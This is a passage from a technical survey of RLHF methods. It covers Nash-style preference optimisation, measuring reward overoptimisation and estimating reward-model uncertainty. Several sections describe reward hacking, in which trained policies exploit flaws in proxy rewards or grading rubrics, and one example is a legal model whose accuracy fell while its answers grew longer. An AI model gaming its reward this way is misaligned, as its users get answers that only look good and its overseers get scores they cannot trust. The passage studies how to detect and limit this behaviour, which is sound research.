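The tuned Llama model even outscored Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 41.4%. But GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent, so part of the gain may come from GPT-4o rating answers higher when they resemble its own. Tsai and colleagues cite a separate study that measured this bias at about 24% on average when one model both generates the training data and judges the result. Their own experiments ran each configuration only once, in the second half of 2024, with models that are long out of date.

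Much of the gain remained when open-weight models supplied the ratings. With Llama 3.1 70B as the rater, the Llama policy reached 40.1%, which preserved 62% of the original improvement. With Mistral Large 2, the Mistral policy reached 16.3%, which preserved 82%. GPT-4o was still the judge, and Tsai and colleagues did not report which model wrote the teacher answers in these runs.

A full run took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs and about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, half for writing teacher answers and half for ratings.

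For the ablations, Tsai and colleagues trained Llama again in a separate configuration and changed one part at a time:

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Teacher answer always preferred | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| Only pairs in which the teacher answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% |

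The version without earlier pairs also started from a different checkpoint, but it trailed a comparable run by a similar margin of 9.9 points. Varying the number of sampled responses from one to seven changed the length-controlled rate by at most 2.1 points, and varying the minimum rating gap from one to five changed it by at most 2.4.

These ablations are weaker evidence than the 6-to-9-point drops suggest. Three of the four changes moved the raw win rate by less than a point, so nearly all of their effect comes from the length adjustment. That adjustment raised the score of the full method, whose responses were the longest at 5,324 characters, and lowered the scores of the other four versions. Tsai and colleagues did not validate the adjustment for such long responses. In the rating-gap experiment, the run with the standard two-point gap scored 37.7%, using a separate pipeline with a cap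 on training steps. That is 6.2 points below the full method in the table, so implementation details can matter as much as the parts under test.

The practical method also departs from the theory. Exact DNO trains the policy to match σ(P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)), which can't exceed σ(1), or about 73%, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. The DPO loss used in practice instead treats the preferred response as certain to win. Rosset and colleagues, who proposed DNO in 2024, handle this by rescaling the rewards and keeping only pairs with a large rating gap. But a large gap on a seven-point scale doesn't necessarily mean a large gap in win rate, and Tsai and colleagues did not test whether it does.

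The other departures are practical. GPT-4o sometimes returned too few ratings, and the teacher answer always came last, so any position bias affected its rating systematically. Tsai and colleagues sampled responses from the policy once per round, so the responses became outdated as training went on. They tested the policy from each round separately but never tested the average of those policies, which the guarantee covers.

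### Fresh samples, teacher answers or the game?

The DNO results provide little evidence about whether the game formulation helps. Since each response gets a single rating, the preference pairs from one prompt cannot form a cycle, and the update is ordinary DPO on new responses. Removing the teacher answers reduces the gain in the ablation configuration from 12.2 points to 5.3. The resulting score of 37.0% matches offline DPO, but the two runs used different data and training budgets, so this does not show that fresh samples are useless.

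Zhang and colleagues provide a closer comparison for INPO. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with each method, without teacher answers. They used either a Bradley-Terry reward model or a preference model as the judge during training.

| Method | Judge in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
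| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

INPO leads iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval even with a reward model, whose preferences contain no cycles. With a preference model, the lead grows to 14.1 points. Most of the advantage therefore comes from something other than handling cyclic preferences. It may come from INPO's squared loss, which has a finite target for each pair, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens. Tuning may also contribute, because Zhang and colleagues report a search over five step sizes for INPO but no search for DPO. When they started from a model that had already been through RLHF, the lead shrank to 6.4 points.

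INPO's lead over DPO variants seems to hold across training runs. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, trained INPO and XPO, a version of DPO with added exploration, three times each. INPO averaged 45.8% on AlpacaEval and XPO 40.8%, with standard deviations of about half a point. The feedback again came from a reward model.

Tiapkin and colleagues found smaller differences when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and used a separate 27-billion-parameter judge. Nash Prox beat online DPO 53.4% of the time, but online DPO beat online IPO 52.8% of the time, even though online IPO is designed to find a Nash policy and online DPO is not. The second penalty in Nash Prox, which stabilises training, made more difference than targeting a Nash policy.

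### Responses that training never finds

INPO learns only from responses that its current policy produces, so training may never sample a good response that is very rare under μ. A small τ makes this problem worse. Win rates can change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to e^(1/τ), so a response that μ almost never gives can be common at the equilibrium.

Nan and colleagues construct a game in which INPO's duality gap stays above a constant, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

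4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4τ)),

where n is the number of pairs per round and T the number of rounds. At τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, INPO would probably still be failing after 1.8 billion pairs. This is a worst case, but it shows that self-play alone does not guarantee enough variety.

Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy to search for opponents. This explorer favours responses on which the current policy and some alternative still differ strongly, given how tightly the existing pairs constrain that difference. ENPO also adds a term that makes the policy's own recent responses more likely, which keeps each update small. Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/τ. The theoretical version needs many judge queries, and the number in round t grows roughly as t³.

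A lighter version, DENPO, replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation. At INPO's default step size, DENPO scored 44.3% on AlpacaEval and INPO scored 45.8%. When Nan and colleagues made the steps eight times as large, INPO fell to 26.8%, below the starting model, while DENPO rose to 47.9%. DENPO's best setting also beat INPO's best on Arena-Hard, by 55.1% to 50.8%. These results show that DENPO tolerates larger steps, but the stabilising term may explain this as much as the exploration does.

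### Solving the game at generation time

A developer without access to a model's weights can still solve the preference game over responses sampled from the model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes two methods for this. Best-of-Nash draws N responses to a prompt, runs a preference model on every pair, computes the Nash policy of the resulting table by linear programming and returns a response drawn from that policy. Nash Mirror Descent approximates the same solution with simple updates and is faster when N is large.

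Using 64 samples, Best-of-Nash raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against the datasets' reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on TL;DR summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. It roughly matched a DPO-trained version of the model on TL;DR, the only dataset of the three that the DPO model had not trained on. Hosseini and colleagues used 100 prompts per dataset, so differences of a few points mean little.

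They also prove that the duality gap is at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the base model and C is one divided by the probability of the base model's rarest response. With ten equally likely responses and an error of one percentage point, the bound is 0.3, so a rival could still win 65% of the time. For whole texts, C is so large that the bound is useless. Hosseini and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case, because a preference model can be badly wrong about a rare response and still have a low average error.

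Comparing all pairs of 64 responses takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt, or twice as many if the preference model reads each pair in both orders. When one response beats all the others, a knockout tournament finds it in 63 comparisons, and checking the winner against the 57 responses it has not met brings the total to 120. The full set of comparisons is necessary only if the check fails. Cycles appear to be rare, so most prompts would probably stop at the check.

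### How to choose

Convergence rates should count for little in the choice, since three rounds of training are too few for any of these bounds to mean much. The practical situation matters more:

- If a reward model passes the test in the third section, iterative DPO on fresh responses is the simplest option. INPO is still worth trying, because its lead over DPO did not depend on cycles.
- If labels arrive in large batches, for example from people, INPO fits well. It needs one label per pair and no estimated win rates.
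- If a judge model can answer throughout training, online IPO is the simplest Nash method. Nash Prox is the better choice when τ is small or when new checkpoints start losing to old ones.
- If the model rarely produces good responses, teacher answers are the most direct remedy. DENPO is an option when no stronger model is available.
- If the weights are out of reach, or a few important prompts justify the cost, the developer can solve the game at generation time.

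A developer who tries any of these methods should compare it with iterative DPO, using the same prompts, the same number of judge queries and equally thorough tuning for both. The developer can rule out the main alternative explanations for a gain by training with each method several times, using a judge unrelated to the teacher and comparing responses of similar length.

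## Measuring reward overoptimisation

The methods in the previous sections all optimise a learned judgement of quality from a reward model, a preference model or a judge. To find out when that judgement stops tracking real quality, researchers need a better score that is not used in training. Human ratings could provide one, but plotting a full curve of quality against optimisation takes many thousands of them, so most measurements rely on a simulation.

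### A large model in place of the labellers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. Its score is the gold reward. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each on up to 90,000 pairs of responses in which the response with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, which removes the arbitrary additive constant.

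The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

Here a sets the early gains and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

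For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below the chosen one. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, and log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of d² = 6.25 nats (using natural logarithms), which takes about 1,400 samples to reach.

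| Samples (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 128 | 3.9 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, 16 samples already give 79% of the largest possible gain. Going far past the peak lowers quality only slightly but takes much more computation, so compute limits would usually stop a developer before overoptimisation did.

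Reinforcement learning can go much further from the starting policy. Its curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), which is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, raising b from 0.3 to 0.35 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 106 nats to 41. Gao and colleagues found that b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while a barely changed, so a policy can be optimised much further against a larger reward model before its true reward starts to fall. Policy size mattered little, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

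PPO also moved much further from the initial policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward. A safe KL limit for one method therefore doesn't carry over to another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward.

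### Why the gold reward falls

Random error alone doesn't produce the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, each extra proxy point adds half a point of gold reward on average, so the expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy.

Quality doesn't always rise and then fall during optimisation. A constant error in the reward model does no harm, as the first section showed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that other errors can make quality decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

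For the gold model's score to fall after early gains, the proxy's errors must get worse on the responses that optimisation favours. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors by checking whether each response contained a word or word fragment that was implausible at that point, given the reward model's training data. For responses without an implausible word or fragment, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs, close to its accuracy on test data. For responses with one, agreement dropped to 58.1%, not far above chance. These responses became more common as training went on.

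### How much optimisation the data can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the simulation with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It measured how the peak gold reward under best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, depends on the number of comparisons M.

The peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. It grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The datasets grew by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so the smallest one covered only two prompts.

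Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a simple model in which gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K, no method can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average.

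They conclude that the KL budget should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so in best-of-n sampling n should grow no faster than M. Their bounds do not determine whether ten times as much data justifies 2.3 extra nats of KL or only half that.

However, this model predicts that the gold reward will plateau rather than fall. Its ideal proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so raising the proxy raises the gold reward by the same amount on average. The budget rule indicates when further optimisation stops helping. The point at which it starts to reduce the gold reward depends on how far the trained proxy falls short of the ideal, which a developer has to measure.

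### What a simulated gold reward cannot show

In the simulation, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. Real labellers sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they wanted, and a policy can learn to produce such answers. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their experiment. A gold model trained on those labellers' choices would reward the same answers, so the gold score could keep rising while the policy became less useful.

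Labels derived from a single gold score also contain no preference cycles or disagreement between groups of people, so the simulation leaves out the problem that Nash learning addresses. Later work that reuses the set-up has the same limits, including the ensemble experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

### Warning signs in a real training run

Developers without a gold reward can periodically grade the policy with a stronger judge that training never uses. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Dropout* while training Qwen3-8B on medical questions. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, graded answers to a separate set of questions against their criteria. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around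 step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. In a second run, on science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

Yang and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when one judge's curve rises while the other's falls. The size of the gap between the judges means little because one may be stricter, but a fixed difference in strictness cannot move the curves in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors could change as the policy changes.

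Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint and measured the share that three frontier models all rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

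The researchers also found a signal of overoptimisation that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the grading criteria in its prompt, and the researchers measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the criteria. Under the weak judge, this likelihood stopped improving in mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in the three-model score, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. Each configuration had only one training run, so the signal needs more testing before a developer relies on it alone.

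A stronger judge doesn't help if it applies the same flawed criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had three frontier models compare the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the starting model on medical prompts. With the criteria, these judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the criteria's weight went to things an answer should include, and very little to things it should avoid.

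Growing answer length is an easy-to-measure warning sign of overoptimisation, but it isn't proof, since some longer answers are better. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose answers grew by 86 words and included more citations during training, while its accuracy on held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. Accuracy had already dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, when the logged KL estimate was still below 0.01, so a KL alarm would probably have missed the early drop.

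A reward model's accuracy before policy training cannot reliably replace these checks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before scoring beat others on validation data, but that their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy optimises against them.

A practical routine combines several measures:

- Score every saved checkpoint with a held-out reward model, trained on separate comparisons and preferably from a different base model. Errors that the two models share will still go unnoticed.
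- Have people or an unrelated judge compare the latest checkpoint with an earlier one, without showing them the training criteria. With 500 comparisons the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, enough to notice a 55% preference but not a 52% one.
- Compare answers of similar length, and read some of the highest-scoring ones.
- Stop when the held-out score has not improved for, say, five evaluations, and keep the best checkpoint. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, this rule would have stopped training at about step 340.
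- Test the chosen checkpoint on new prompts. The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, for the same reason that best-of-n picks overrated responses.

### When a KL penalty is enough

In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. For a given distance between the policy and its starting point, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

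In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove when a penalty can and cannot protect quality. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. Whether the penalty works depends on how often the error is extremely large. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose the reward model's error has a heavy tail, with a probability of 1/t³ of exceeding t. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by 1.5 points with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.013 nats. Errors above a million can produce the same gain with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed error,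 some policy gets an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while being no more useful than the reference policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

If errors are normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, a policy can't gain much reward from rare, large errors without moving far from the reference policy. With a standard deviation of one point, a policy would need errors above 10 points in a tenth of its responses to gain about one point, which requires a KL divergence of 5 nats. If the error is also independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without bound, even though some of the optimisation goes into increasing the error.

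The assumption that error is independent of true utility is the weak point. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of utility but is large only for responses of middling utility. As selection for high proxy reward becomes stricter, nearly all selected responses come from this group, so true utility stops growing.

Kwa and colleagues' tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, suggested light tails. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, since using its best result in 1% of responses would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. They therefore attribute the overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments to dependence between error and utility. This is plausible, although a search can miss extreme scores and nobody has tested the OpenAI models from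 those experiments for heavy tails in this way.

One remedy for heavy tails is to use a bounded reward, such as the win rate in the preference game. Another is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to responses that have become far more likely than before. For the policy in the example above, the KL divergence is 0.013 nats, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 6.9 nats.

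Even with light tails, a KL penalty is imprecise. Dai and colleagues point out that it ignores where the reward model has data, so it can block improvements in well-covered text and still allow small moves into unfamiliar text. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards policies whose reward barely changes when their weights change slightly, because the reward model tends to be more accurate for those policies. In its RLHF experiments, this method gave higher win rates than a KL penalty, with GPT models as judges.

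### Retraining the reward model between rounds

The most direct response to unfamiliar text is to label it. In iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, train a new reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues predicted from their curve that, if a and b stay constant and k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, the final gold reward will be b·d·log k higher than with a single round. The second round adds 0.69 times b·d, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29.

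Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxy reward models with 70 and 160 million parameters. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, but for most methods the gains flattened after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

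The best version pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the original model each time. After one round, the gold reward turned negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high KL. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights often failed to recover from overoptimisation, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

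Part of the improvement may come from having more data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, although their models and data were different. The first round here had about 1,000 comparisons, and the pooled fourth round had about 4,000. But fresh comparisons also help on their own, since reward models trained only on the latest round's data did clearly better than those from the first round.

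The flattening broadly matches the predicted logarithm, but it does not cleanly test the formula, which assumes that each round continues from the last policy. These models are also tiny by 2026 standards. The safer lessons for developers are to keep old comparisons and to restart from the original model when a policy has overoptimised.

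## Estimating how uncertain a reward model is

Held-out judges and human spot checks detect overoptimisation once it has begun. An uncertainty estimate gives each score a margin of error, so training can discount uncertain scores before the policy exploits them. Most estimators measure how much a score could change while the reward model still fits the comparisons it was trained on, and they differ mainly in which parts of the model they let vary. Others instead measure how much people disagree.

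### Disagreement that has no effect

Suppose reward model A scores two responses 3 and 2, and reward model B scores them 1 and 0. Both models score the first response one point higher than the second, so they agree completely on the comparison. Yet each response's score has a variance of 2 across the two models. This variance comes entirely from the harmless per-prompt constant described in the first section.

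This trap is large in practice. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained an ensemble of ten reward models on the same 50,000 or so comparisons and found that they gave the same response very different scores. For the same ensemble, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, set the variance of single scores beside the variance of the gap between the preferred and the rejected response:

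| RewardBench category | Median variance of one score | Median variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat, hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

If the errors in the two scores were independent, the variance of the gap would be about twice that of a single score. It is lower in every category. Single scores make the ensemble look less certain about reasoning than about chat, even though its members agree almost perfectly on the reasoning gaps.

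The training set-up probably explains the pattern. The ten models are ten linear output layers, or heads, on one shared network. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2B with a single head, added nine more, froze the network and trained only the heads for half an epoch. A head's gradient depends only on how the two responses' features differ, so training never corrects the random starting weights on features that the responses share. With the network frozen, the loss is convex, so longer training would bring the heads to nearly the same reward gaps on familiar data. Their disagreement about those gaps may therefore reflect short training as much as limited data.

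Centring removes the constant by subtracting each member's average score over all sampled responses to the prompt. Both A and B then have scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so no variance remains. The average should cover a reasonable number of responses, because disagreement about one response affects the variance of the others. If one of four responses has a variance of 16 and the members agree exactly on the rest, centring gives it a variance of 9 and each of the others a variance of 1. Alternatively, one can compute the variance across members of the score gap between two responses.

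*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimators from ETH Zurich, centres the scores during training. The loss for its ensembles includes a small penalty on (r(x, y) + r(x, y'))², which is zero when one score is as far above 0 as the other is below it. For a prompt with one pair, this fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to both scores, without changing the gap between them. If the data include every pairing of three responses, the penalty is zero only when all three scores are 0, so it also shrinks the gaps slightly.

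### Ensembles and cheaper substitutes

A full ensemble consists of K separately fine-tuned reward models. The members usually start from the same pretrained language model and differ in the random initial weights of the new output layer. Developers may also train each member on a different random sample of the comparisons (bootstrapping). Because every layer can differ between members, a full ensemble can capture more epistemic uncertainty than the methods that need less compute and storage, although it misses any error that all members share. It also needs K times as much compute for training and scoring, and K times as much storage. One Gemma 2B reward model takes up 9.34 GB on disk, so ten take up over 90 GB.

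Heads on a shared network need far less compute and memory. The ten heads of Banerjee and colleagues have 20,480 weights in total, and a single pass through the network produces all ten scores. Training the heads took 7 hours on four GPUs, after 51 hours for the initial model. But the heads can differ only in how they weight the network's features. If no feature separates a real citation from an invented one, differences between the heads' scores cannot reveal that the citation is invented.

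LoRA (low-rank adaptation) ensembles are a compromise. A LoRA adapter leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix it adapts. At rank 16, an adapter for a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has 65,536 weights, 1.6% as many as the matrix itself. Adapters can change the features, but each one needs its own pass through the network. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) warn in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that this can become a serious bottleneck in policy training, where every sample needs a score.

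Monte Carlo dropout uses one trained model to imitate an ensemble. It switches off randomly chosen units, scores the response and repeats this with other random selections. *RewardUQ* applies it to a policy trained with DPO, whose implicit reward is τ log(π/μ). The dropout layer sits just before the output layer, so the earlier layers run only once for all 20 selections. The spread of the scores depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

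A variance estimated from a small ensemble is unreliable. If the scores are normally distributed, the variance estimate from an ensemble of K members has a relative standard error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 100% for three members, 47% for ten and 32% for twenty. Banerjee and colleagues simulated the effect on policies that gave less weight to rewards with a high estimated variance. Policies that ignored uncertainty ended up worse than their starting point 3.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for policies that used variances from ten members and 5.2% for those that used variances from three.

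### A margin of error from the last layer

The last layer of a reward model computes r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the vector of the network's features for the response and θ is the vector of their weights. If the features are fixed, all uncertainty about the score comes from uncertainty about θ, and the comparison data determine how large that uncertainty is.

Assume that θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ in every direction. For comparison i, let dᵢ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior of θ is

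(λ/2)‖θ‖² − log σ(θᵀd₁) − … − log σ(θᵀdₙ).

Its second derivative shows how quickly the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. Differentiating twice gives the matrix

Σ = λI + w₁d₁d₁ᵀ + … + wₙdₙdₙᵀ,

where wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and pᵢ is the predicted probability of the choice that the labeller made. The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a normal distribution with covariance Σ⁻¹. The score is linear in θ, so its variance is

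φᵀΣ⁻¹φ.

Suppose there are two features and λ = 1. In 100 comparisons, the two responses differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second, and the model predicts an even split, so each wᵢ is 1/4. Σ then has 26 and 1 on its diagonal. The estimated reward has a standard deviation of about 0.2 for a response with features (1, 0) and 3 for a response with features (0, 3).

The problem with the constant recurs here, because the differences dᵢ contain no information about features that both responses share. Replacing φ in the formula with the difference between two responses' features solves it.

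Zhang and colleagues build their matrix from each response's features separately, which can hide uncertainty. Suppose one feature is +1 for English text and −1 for French, and every response in the data is in English. No comparison then shows how much people like French answers. With Σ as above, this feature alone contributes 4/λ to the variance of the reward gap between a French and an English answer. With separate features and N comparisons, it contributes only 4/(λ + 2N), so the estimated uncertainty shrinks as more English-only comparisons are added.

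Both versions take little computation. With 2,048 features, the calculation takes about 4 million multiplications per response, while the network takes billions. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the score's error is at most a multiple of this standard deviation plus a constant. Their proof assumes an infinitely wide network, and the formula doesn't account for errors in a real network's features.

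*RewardUQ* drops the weights wᵢ, which lets a developer update Σ with little computation as new comparisons arrive. Because no weight exceeds 1/4, dropping them at least halves the standard deviation wherever the data outweigh the prior.

### Estimators that measure disagreement among people

A reward model can also output a mean m and a variance s² for each response. The predicted chance that y beats y' is then the average of σ(m − m' + ε), where ε is normal noise with variance s² + s'². More noise pulls the prediction towards 50%, so the variance represents aleatoric uncertainty.

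Comparisons of a single pair of responses are not enough to separate the mean reward gap from the noise. A gap of 1 without noise gives a predicted preference of 73%, and so does a mean gap of 2 with a noise variance of about 7.6. Telling these cases apart requires comparisons with other responses, and even then the result depends on the noise being normally distributed.

Banerjee and colleagues get a similar quantity without training. They ask a language model to rate a text's aesthetic value on behalf of a diverse population and return a range, which should be wider if people are likely to disagree. To estimate both kinds of uncertainty, a developer can train several models that each predict a mean and a variance. The average of their variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of their centred means estimates the epistemic part.

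### Quantiles and conformal intervals

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, published in June, train a reward model to predict an interval for a response's rating. Their method, UARM, uses numerical ratings instead of comparisons, and these fix the constant. It has three steps:

1. The model learns to predict evenly spaced quantiles of the rating. For the 90% quantile, each point of error costs nine times as much when the prediction is too low as when it is too high. The loss is therefore lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction.
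2. For each rating in a held-out calibration set, one counts how many neighbouring gaps between quantiles it takes to cover the rating, using the narrowest block of each size.
3. With 99 calibration ratings and a target of 90%, one takes the 90th smallest count. The interval for a new response is its narrowest block of that many gaps.

The last two steps are a form of conformal prediction. Suppose the new response and the calibration responses are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new count is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the interval covers the new rating at least 90% of the time on average. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches at least 90% for nearly every individual response if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones and each rating distribution has a single peak.

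The interval has to cover a rating, so its width includes disagreement among raters as well as the model's uncertainty from limited training data. It stays wide for responses that raters disagree about, no matter how much data the model is trained on.

Pan and colleagues tested UARM on three datasets. For each method, they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and used R², where 1 is a perfect prediction, to measure how well the predicted scores explained the ratings.

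| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best other method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

These figures depend on both the accuracy of the scores and the quality of the uncertainty estimates, and each method is evaluated on a different half of the responses. The reported errors imply that the ratings had a variance of about 1.3 in the ensemble's half of UltraFeedback and 1.9 in UARM's. The same error gives a lower R² when the ratings vary less. The main results also omit how often the intervals contained the ratings, which is the property the method guarantees.

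Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their reported experiments use only fixed test sets. They leave broader tests of policy training to future work and warn that a severe change in the responses could make the intervals unreliable. UARM is meant to give responses with wide intervals less influence in GRPO. The formula for this uses the full interval width where it should use the half-width, so it would overstate the variance of normally distributed ratings fourfold.

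| Estimator | Network passes per response | What the spread captures |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | K | Epistemic, except for shared errors |
| Heads on one network | 1 | Epistemic, in the heads only |
| LoRA ensemble | K | Epistemic, in the adapters and heads |
| Dropout before the output layer | 1, plus 1 for μ with DPO | Roughly epistemic, on a scale that depends on the dropout rate |
| Last-layer Bayesian | 1 | Epistemic, in the last layer only |
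| Mean and variance | 1 | Aleatoric |
| Quantiles with conformal calibration | 1 | Both, without separating them |

### How to test an estimate

Developers need several tests, because a useless estimator can pass most of them individually.

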